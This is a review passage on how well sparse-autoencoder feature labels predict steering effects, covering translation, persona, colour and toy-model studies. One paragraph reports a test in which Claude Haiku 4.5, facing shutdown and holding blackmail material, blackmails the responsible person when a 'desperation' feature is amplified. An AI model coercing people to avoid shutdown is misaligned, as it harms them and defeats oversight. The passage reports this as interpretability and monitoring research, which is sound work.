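Judging a feature by whether it helps with a task also avoids the problem of changing words. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues did this for translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B in *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026). They looked for SAE features that were often and strongly active at certain points in translation prompts, in four settings: English to Chinese, Chinese to English, and Chinese to Japanese with the instruction in either Chinese or English. In each model, 22 features qualified in all four.

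If such a feature starts the model translating, doubling its activity should improve translations and ablating it should make them worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with COMET, an automatic score for translation quality, on 862 texts they hadn't used to find the features. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features behaved this way in all four settings. Doubling its activity raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and ablating it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

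They also count a single successful feature in Gemma 3, but there the count depends on requiring a large effect. In every setting, doubling any of six other features helped and ablating it hurt, but mostly by less than one point.

All 22 features in each model had passed a test for consistent direction. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated a feature, at least 95% of the variation in the resulting changes to the model's hidden state lay along one line. Features pass this test easily close to their own layer, where ablation always removes a multiple of the same decoder vector. A feature can therefore have a consistent direction inside the model but a negligible or erratic effect on what the model writes.

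One success in 22 is the closest available estimate of this rate, but it comes from applying one presumption to all 22 features, not from testing carefully chosen labels. A feature that is active on every translation prompt might represent the name of a language, in which case it would be unsurprising if doubling it didn't improve the translation. Some of the features that failed clearly had another important effect. Ablating a layer-12 feature in Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score.

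The successful features generally worked in new languages too. Nguyen and colleagues tested them in 23 settings, which included the original four and covered languages such as Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling helped and ablation hurt in every setting. In Gemma 3, doubling helped in 22 of the 23 settings, and ablation hurt in 22.

On English-to-Chinese prompts, doubling the Gemma 2 feature reduced the share of outputs that weren't Chinese translations from 35.6% to 21.9%, and ablating it raised the share to 52.9%. This supports a label like "start translating" more than "translate well". It also supports the reply about copying, since one feature helps produce text in languages that share few words.

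Doubling this feature made little difference to how well the model summarised texts or found names in them, which suggests that the feature is specific to translation. However, the model was already so bad at both tasks that any harm would have been hard to see.

Recurrence was a useful filter here. Of the 42 features that qualified for English to Chinese, 20 did not recur in the other settings, and doubling the best of those 20 improved the score by only 0.65 points. The feature that worked was among the 22 that did recur.

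### Features that do keep their effect

Effects are more consistent for features that researchers selected for their effects. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents who is speaking: the usual assistant, a character the user has asked it to play, or a character in a story. The researchers kept a feature only if a judge model detected a clear steering effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs, for at least two of six combinations of prompt type and steering direction.

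The remaining features included some for a tone, such as "childlike", and some for a concept, such as "teacher". Danilov and colleagues checked how many of them also had a consistent effect when the model generated text as the assistant.

| Features | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 100% of 5 | 94% of 48 | 94% of 36 |
| Concept | 100% of 2 | 92% of 24 | 71% of 42 |

These rates aren't representative of features in general, because the filters kept only 529 of about 69,000 features and selected for consistent effects. But they show that when a feature's label describes its effects to begin with, those effects often carry over from one kind of prompt to another. The judge looked at the style and content of whole passages, so a feature could pass even if it promoted different words each time.

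Six of these features gave characters the habits of an assistant, such as asking whether the user had any questions. Five of the six worked on the assistant and on characters the model was playing, but not on characters in stories. "Offers help" is too broad a label for such a feature, and "the speaker offers the user help" would be more accurate, since a character in a story isn't talking to the user.

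### Predicting which features will be consistent

Running dozens of interventions per feature takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which features are likely to have consistent effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict this from properties that can be calculated without intervening, such as how many other decoder vectors point in similar directions, which tokens the feature directly promotes, and which other features tend to be active with it.

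Duan studied 300 SAE features in each of four models, adding each feature's decoder vector to the residual stream at the last token of many texts, including some on which the feature is normally inactive. Duan measured a feature's stability as the average cosine between the change in the logits on each text and the mean change over all texts. Because the added vector is the same for every text, any variation in its effect must come from the context.

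The rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.55 in GPT-2 Small, 0.59 in Pythia-70M, 0.40 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B. How often a feature is active, the predictor most like recurrence, did much worse by itself. Its correlations, averaged over eight measures of stability and side effects, were lower by 0.19 in Gemma and by 0.39 to 0.45 in the other models.

In a more practical test, Duan ranked features that the predictor hadn't seen, then steered with the best and worst of them on new texts. Duan counted exactly opposite effects as agreeing in this test.

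| Model | Features per group | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32 | 0.610 | 0.538 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 | 0.212 |

The prediction held for the two small, old models. In Gemma and Llama, the differences in stability could easily be due to chance, but the features predicted to be clean disturbed other features less. In Llama, the clean features affected 0.209 later features per unit of effect on the logits, compared with 0.281 for the messy group.

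The low stability in the two larger models is more worrying than the failed prediction. If the effects on different texts are about equally large, an average cosine of $s$ with the mean effect corresponds to an average cosine of roughly $s^2$ between pairs of effects. A stability of 0.2 is then about 0.04 on Hoang and colleagues' scale, and their threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a stability of 0.89. Even the best group in Pythia falls just short of that.

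These features were a sample of ordinary ones, not selected for recurrence or a good label. The push may also have been too weak to be informative in Gemma, because its activations are very large compared with a single decoder vector.

### The same feature at different strengths

All the results above depend on how strongly the researchers intervened. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, criticise the habit of labelling a feature from the passages that activate it most and then confirming the label by steering at one typical strength. They steered with single features, groups of features and random directions at several strengths.

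One feature in Qwen3-1.7B got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it is most active in answers that open by denying having thoughts or emotions. They steered with it while asking the model questions such as whether it is sentient:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Subtracting the feature's direction made disclaimers rarer, as the label predicts. Adding it also made them rarer, although the label predicts that they would stay common. At +500, the model often wrote instead in a contemplative voice about pondering the nature of thought.

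With steering at +500, 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive, compared with 7 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check for broken text flagged none of the answers at +500, so a researcher relying on it would have thought the text in the new voice was fluent.

A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B is the cleaner example, and the change appeared when they subtracted the direction. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as without steering. Suppressing disclaimers alone would be unlikely to produce "we" in every answer, so the label leaves out part of what the direction does.

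It is unclear how common such switches are. Another Qwen feature's theme became fairly steadily more prominent as strength increased. A third feature seemed to switch, but 88.9% of its outputs at the critical strength were loops or nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened their 50 top-ranked Qwen features under a rule fixed in advance and found no further coherent switch. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because Qwen's text had usually broken down by the strengths at which its voice changed.

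If a feature's effect switches at high strength, that matters less for a label in an attribution graph than for a label used for steering. The graph shows the feature at its natural activity, which is never negative, while +500 is about a third of the average length of Qwen's activations at that layer. So the label "AI self-disclaimer" could be right for every graph in which the feature appears. But researchers often test labels from graphs at unnatural strengths, as Birardi and Paulo did in their swaps and Harrasse and colleagues did with their clusters. The results may be weak evidence about the feature's role in the graph.

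The best strength also differs between features and models. The translation features that Nguyen and colleagues found helped most at two to three times their natural activity, and beyond that the benefit levelled off or reversed. Mao and colleagues scaled the features for extracting facts and answering in the full memory system, and measured the share of facts that the system recalled:

| Model | Unchanged | Ablated | 2× | 5× | 10× |
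|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.838 | 0.794 | 0.838 | 0.218 | 0.866 |
| 8B | 0.900 | 0.240 | 0.922 | 0.932 | 0.918 |
| 14B | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.794 | 0.964 |

In the 8B model, ablating the features greatly reduced recall and amplifying them slightly improved it, as one would hope. In the 4B model, amplifying by 5 severely reduced recall, while amplifying by 10 slightly improved it, so testing only at 5 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only at 10. In the 14B model, ablating the features raised recall.

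A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, and subtracted their directions while the model wrote ordinary text such as a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left the recipe intact. Subtracting all three together sometimes left only the outline of a recipe, with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and steps. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs across all their prompts, and in none of 360 when they used five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the intervention. Testing the three original features only one at a time would have suggested that they had nothing to do with recipes.

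## What separates features that look alike but act differently

A feature can seem to lose its effect in a new context because its label was too broad from the start. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe such a case from Anthropic. They asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word, and found two cross-layer transcoder features that both seemed to represent "green". Both sit in similar middle layers and activate on the word "green" and in similar passages, mostly code that deals with the colour. The tokens they most promote are all related to green. On the question about grass, both were active on the same token.

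Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A left it unchanged. Goel and colleagues then asked for the hex value of green, the six-digit code that web pages use for a colour. This time, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

If someone had only checked that both features were active on both questions, the evidence would have supported "green" equally for each, and both would have received that label despite doing different things. More questions about leaves and limes would probably have given the same result. The label isn't exactly false for either feature, but it doesn't help predict which answers depend on which feature.

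The comparison is incomplete because Goel and colleagues don't report what inhibiting Feature B does to the hex code, so Feature B might matter for both questions. They also report only whether the answer changed, not how far its probability fell. Feature A directly promotes "green" tokens, so it may have made "Green" slightly more likely on the grass question without deciding the answer.

### What each feature feeds

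Much of a feature's effect on the output comes through later features, so Goel and colleagues looked at which later features A and B feed. Feature A feeds features for writing hex codes, such as one that predicts the next digits. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including a "say green" feature.

They ranked these connections by TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had defined in 2025. It starts from a fixed weight between a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$:

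$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^{T} W_{enc,t}$$

This is how strongly the source's decoder vectors, added up over the layers in between, point along the target's encoder vector.

The trouble with using $V_{st}$ alone is interference. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight, even if the two are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. TWERA multiplies the weight by a measure of shared activity:

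$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation.

In an invented example, the source is a "green" feature, and each of three targets is active on five tokens, always at strength 2. The source has strength 3 on four of the "say green" target's tokens, one of the hex target's tokens and none of the game target's tokens. For "say green", the fraction is (4 × 3 × 2)/(5 × 2) = 2.4.

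| Target | Fixed weight | Source's average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say green" | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| "Write hex digits" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| "Say a game name" | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed weights alone would have put the game feature first.

TWERA can also overcorrect. Ameisen and colleagues found that many pairs with a tiny fixed weight had a high TWERA, so the ranking depends heavily on which features happen to be active together. TWERA also leaves out effects that pass through attention or through a third feature.

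The fraction also handles inhibition poorly. If a source keeps a target switched off, the two are rarely active together, so the fraction is close to zero even though the source strongly affects the target. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports a feature of this kind in FLUX.1, an image generator. The feature activates most on the word "dog", but in the attribution graph it has many negative edges to cat features.

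When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the ordinary dog features, a dog became a cat in only 1 of 36 images. When they suppressed those features less strongly but also inverted this feature, 36% of the dogs became cats. Because the suppression strength also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inversion. Still, although dogs activate this feature, its effect seems closer to "not a cat" than to "dog".

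TWERA is a measure of recurrence because it averages one connection over a lot of text. It shows which downstream features a feature feeds into, whereas a simple tally would only count how often the feature is active. But people also label the downstream features by reading the passages that activate them most, so if "say green" is a bad label, we will misread Feature B too.

### Picking the one that steers

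Goel and colleagues' second example is the question of what colour a sapphire is. They compare three features that all promote tokens related to blue. One feeds features for naming the colour blue, one feeds features for the red, green and blue channels of a screen colour, and the third seems to be about colour in general. The answer changed, from "blue" to "red", only when they inhibited the first feature.

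To see whether this works more widely, they collected 10 groups of three to five features. The features in a group had similar descriptions, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked each group from most to least likely to be that feature. Goel and colleagues converted the right feature's place into a score,

$$\frac{\text{place} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

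which is 0 if Opus puts it first and 1 if Opus puts it last. They repeated each ranking with the features in different orders and averaged.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so activating examples did barely better than chance. The score was low partly because Goel and colleagues deliberately chose groups whose usual descriptions look alike, so it doesn't show how well such descriptions work on ordinary features.

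The improvement from downstream features is also modest. In a group of four, the right feature would move from an average rank of about 2.4 to about 2.1. The result comes from only 10 groups and has no error bars, so the improvement could shrink or disappear in a larger sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat the post like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting, which seems right.

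The method was also applied to features related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. It normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several candidate features, only one fed features for acting on desperation, while the others fed features for discussing it. Amplifying that one made the model blackmail the person, and amplifying the others had no effect. Someone who relied on top passages to choose a "desperation" feature to monitor could easily have picked one of the others. The experiment shows what the feature can cause when amplified, but not how often it causes anything without amplification.

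### Why more activations may not help

Collecting activations on more prompts won't always separate features that look alike, because Guo and colleagues proved that activations don't in general determine an intervention's effect. For example, if a model has two internal quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal on every natural prompt, its output could follow the rule $F = x_1$ or the rule $G = x_2$. Both rules give the same output on every natural prompt, but they respond differently to an intervention. On a prompt where both quantities are 3, setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the output to 0 under $F$ and leaves it at 3 under $G$.

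The general argument works in the same way. Take any response function $F$ and any direction $\zeta$ along which the observed activations never differ. If $x_0$ is one of those activations, then

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,\zeta^{T}(x - x_0)$$

agrees with $F$ on all of them, because the added term is zero there. But an intervention that adds $\zeta$ to the activation now changes the output by an extra $t\lVert\zeta\rVert^2$, and $t$ can be any number. The activation data are therefore compatible with an effect of any size, in either direction.

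How much this proof matters depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues grouped theirs by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in each evaluation group. The activations from 11 prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, and a typical steering vector lay almost entirely outside those ten. The proof no longer applies if the prompts are so varied that their activations differ in every direction. It therefore matters most for a few prompts from one template, which is how people often look for recurrence. Even with varied prompts, some features are hard to tell apart because they are nearly always active together.

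Linear probes did much worse than gradients at predicting the direction of ablation effects (17–35% correct, against 91–97%), partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Probes look better when the comparison is limited to the 331 combinations of feature and task for which both methods predicted a noticeable average effect. The two methods agreed on the direction in 217 of these, about two thirds. This suggests that a feature's activity carries some information about what the feature does, but not enough to replace a gradient or an experiment.

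### How far the objection reaches attribution graphs

An edge in an attribution graph shows how strongly one feature acts on another. That strength comes from the weights of the model and the dictionary, not from a correlation across prompts, so Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to the edges directly.

Much of what people do around a graph, however, uses activations alone. They choose labels from the passages that activate a feature most, and they count the prompts on which it is active. Birardi and Paulo's rules assign a feature's role from where its activation peaks. Features that such rules assign the same role can therefore still differ in the way A and B do.

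The edges also capture less than the gradients that Guo and colleagues tested, which pass through the rest of the original model, including its attention and normalisation. An attribution graph freezes both, so the 91–97% score does not apply to it.

The objection can also return in a less obvious way. Two transcoders could agree on all natural text and still respond differently when a feature changes, as $F$ and $G$ do, and the edges depend on those responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of a transcoder with the real MLP suggests that this is also a practical concern.

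### Perfect matches that never activate

In a real language model, there is no list of correct labels to check against. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a toy model with known right answers. The model compresses 32 numbers, most of them zero on any input, into 8 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. After training, it represented 22 of the 32 well, and these are the concepts an SAE should find.

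Bal trained SAEs on the 8-dimensional activations and checked them in two steps:

1. For each concept, find the SAE feature whose decoder vector points most nearly along the concept's direction. A cosine of at least 0.90, ignoring the sign, counts as a match.
2. Present the concept by itself, ablate the matching feature, and compare the fall in the concept's reconstructed value with the movement of all the others.

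A good SAE, with four features active at a time, had a matching feature for each of the 22 concepts. Two of these features matched with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but never activated in 500 presentations of their concept, so ablating them did nothing.

In a poor SAE, with 13 features active at a time, the nearest feature never activated for 17 of the 22 concepts. Bal's abstract describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 bar, but according to the paper's details, only one of the 17 passed it. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 18 concepts had a match in the poor SAE, and 3 of those matches never activated. The rerun's rates, 3 in 18 and 2 in 22, are the better guide to how often a good match fails.

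The good SAE's failures occur because the toy model stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single feature for each line, and since a feature's activation can't be negative, it activates for only one concept of the pair. The cosine test ignores the sign, so it counts the feature as a match for both.

When Bal steered one of these features in the negative direction, the concept it never activates for rose 310 times as much as the other concepts moved on average. The feature was therefore effective for producing that concept even though it couldn't be used to detect it.

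This matters for tests that subtract a feature's direction, because subtracting it may add whatever the opposite direction represents. That might be why a "we" voice appeared when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a disclaimer feature, though this is a guess.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts from beekeeping to law, each with eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts matched a feature, and one of those seven features never activated for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

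One feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and the same handful of features recurred across three separate batches of concepts. Adding prompts from a single template increased the overlap. A feature that is the nearest match for both astronomy and law is unlikely to be correctly labeled as either, much like the features that Friedman and Song found in unrelated factual edits.

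### Input descriptions and output descriptions

Features A and B had the same input description and the same output description. More commonly, a single feature's input and output descriptions disagree. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this for 100 SAE features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and measured the rise in probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, adjusted for its rank.

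Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, which suggests that standard descriptions are least reliable in the middle layers, where both "green" features are.

One layer-8 feature activates on "primary" and directly promotes that word. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 feature for "hair", which has an output score of 0.81, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. If both features recurred in twenty graphs, that count wouldn't show that "primary" is a fair description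 of the first feature's input, while "say 'hair'" is a fair description of the second feature's effect.

A feature can have clear inputs and still get a low input score. For example, a feature that activates on names of states and promotes "governor" would score zero, because the two sets of words differ. Part of the disagreement between the scores therefore comes from how they are defined.

Selecting features with high output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the promoted tokens, though this result is a little circular because the output score concerns the same tokens. On a separate steering benchmark for Gemma-2-9B, the selection raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

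Verbal descriptions show a similar split between what activates a feature and what it does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a judge model a feature's description and asked it which of three sets of text the subject model had written while that feature was amplified. The other two sets were written while random features were amplified. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating passages and 57% with descriptions based on promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. The token-based descriptions were worse at predicting what activates a feature, and combining the two kinds did best on both tests.

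A feature can be easier to label when we know both what activates it and what it promotes. For example, one feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the idea of war. Neither half is a good label alone, but together they suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". Other features may have no usable input description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in what activates it. A researcher who looked for it only on prompts about reputation could easily miss it.

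Features with similar descriptions can also have different directions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features by how their activity correlates with a behaviour was a suboptimal way to steer, but that features with directions close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. Comparing the decoder vectors of two features that look alike is therefore a quick first check, although similar vectors wouldn't guarantee the same effect on every prompt.

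### A test for the two "green" features

Goel and colleagues' results suggest the label "green in hex codes" for Feature A and "name the colour green" for Feature B. To test these labels, researchers should write down the results each label implies before running any experiments, and include some near-miss prompts for which a plausible rival label implies a different result. The table gives the predicted effect of inhibiting each feature.

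| Question | Answer | Feature A | Feature B | Rival label that the question tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is grass? | Green | None (observed) | Answer changes (observed) | "Green" in any form, for A |
| What is the hex value of green? | 00FF00 | Answer changes (observed) | Little or none | "Green" in any form, for B |
| What is the hex value of blue? | 0000FF | Little or none | Little or none | "Any hex colour", for A |
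| What colour is grass, in French? | Vert | Little or none | Answer changes | "Say the English word 'green'", for B |
| What is the surname of the author of *The Fault in Our Stars*? | Green | Little or none | Little or none | "Say the word 'green'", for B |
| What colour is a sapphire? | Blue | Little or none | Little or none | "Name any colour", for B |

The last four questions support the labels more than another forty about green objects would, because they can rule out rival interpretations that would otherwise limit how probable the labels could become.

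The record for each question should show whether the feature is active, whether it survives pruning, and what it feeds. Feature B should feed "say green" on the grass question, and Feature A should feed the hex features when the answer is a code. If Feature B is active on the sapphire question but has almost no influence there, its label is not in serious trouble, though strong positive edges to "say blue" would be a serious problem for it.

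Inhibiting a feature that is already at zero does nothing, so an inactive feature passes some of these tests automatically. A better test in those cases is to add the feature at the strength it had on the grass question. Adding Feature B to the sapphire question should push the answer towards "green". If it only makes colour words in general more likely, "name any colour" is the better label.

The interventions also need controls. One could draw 19 random features with similar activity from the same layer and measure how much intervening on each changes the answer's probability. If the labelled feature is no different from them, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest change. But a feature can easily have a larger effect than random ones, and each "green" feature is a much stricter control for the other.

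Mazur and colleagues show how much the choice of control can matter. Their image generator tends to draw red stop signs even when the prompt asks for white ones. They suppressed a "red" feature together with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator judged 240 images per condition without knowing which condition each image came from.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
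|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Suppressing the features selected using the graph looks 26 percentage points better than suppressing "red" alone, but its advantage over suppressing an equal number of features chosen by shared activity is about five points and not statistically significant. Using the graph may have made the suppression more precise, since it destroyed the object less often.

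The same questions should then be asked in other kinds of text, such as a story, a chat and a comment in a program. A single feature's effect often varies between prompts, so a result from one template is weak evidence about the others. Predictions should again be made before the tests. For example, the model should need Feature B when a character in a story describes a lawn, and Feature A when a line of code sets a background to 00FF00.

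Finally, one should vary the strength of the push, starting within the range that the feature reaches on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues found that gradients reliably identify the most effective feature only for small pushes. They tested 28 combinations of model and task. The gradient ranked the feature with the largest response first in all 28 when the push was one standard deviation, in 16 when it equaled the feature's maximum activation, and in only 5 when it was five times that maximum. Random choice would be right in about 3. If Feature B changes the answer only at five times its natural maximum, that is weak evidence about what it does in a graph, and the direction's effect may also switch at high strength.

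If there is time for only one of these runs, it should be the one that inhibits Feature B on the question about the hex value of green. If the code stays at 00FF00 and its probability hardly changes, the two features are as separate as their downstream connections suggest. If the code changes, the label "name the colour green" is too narrow for Feature B, and plain "green" was a better label than it seemed.
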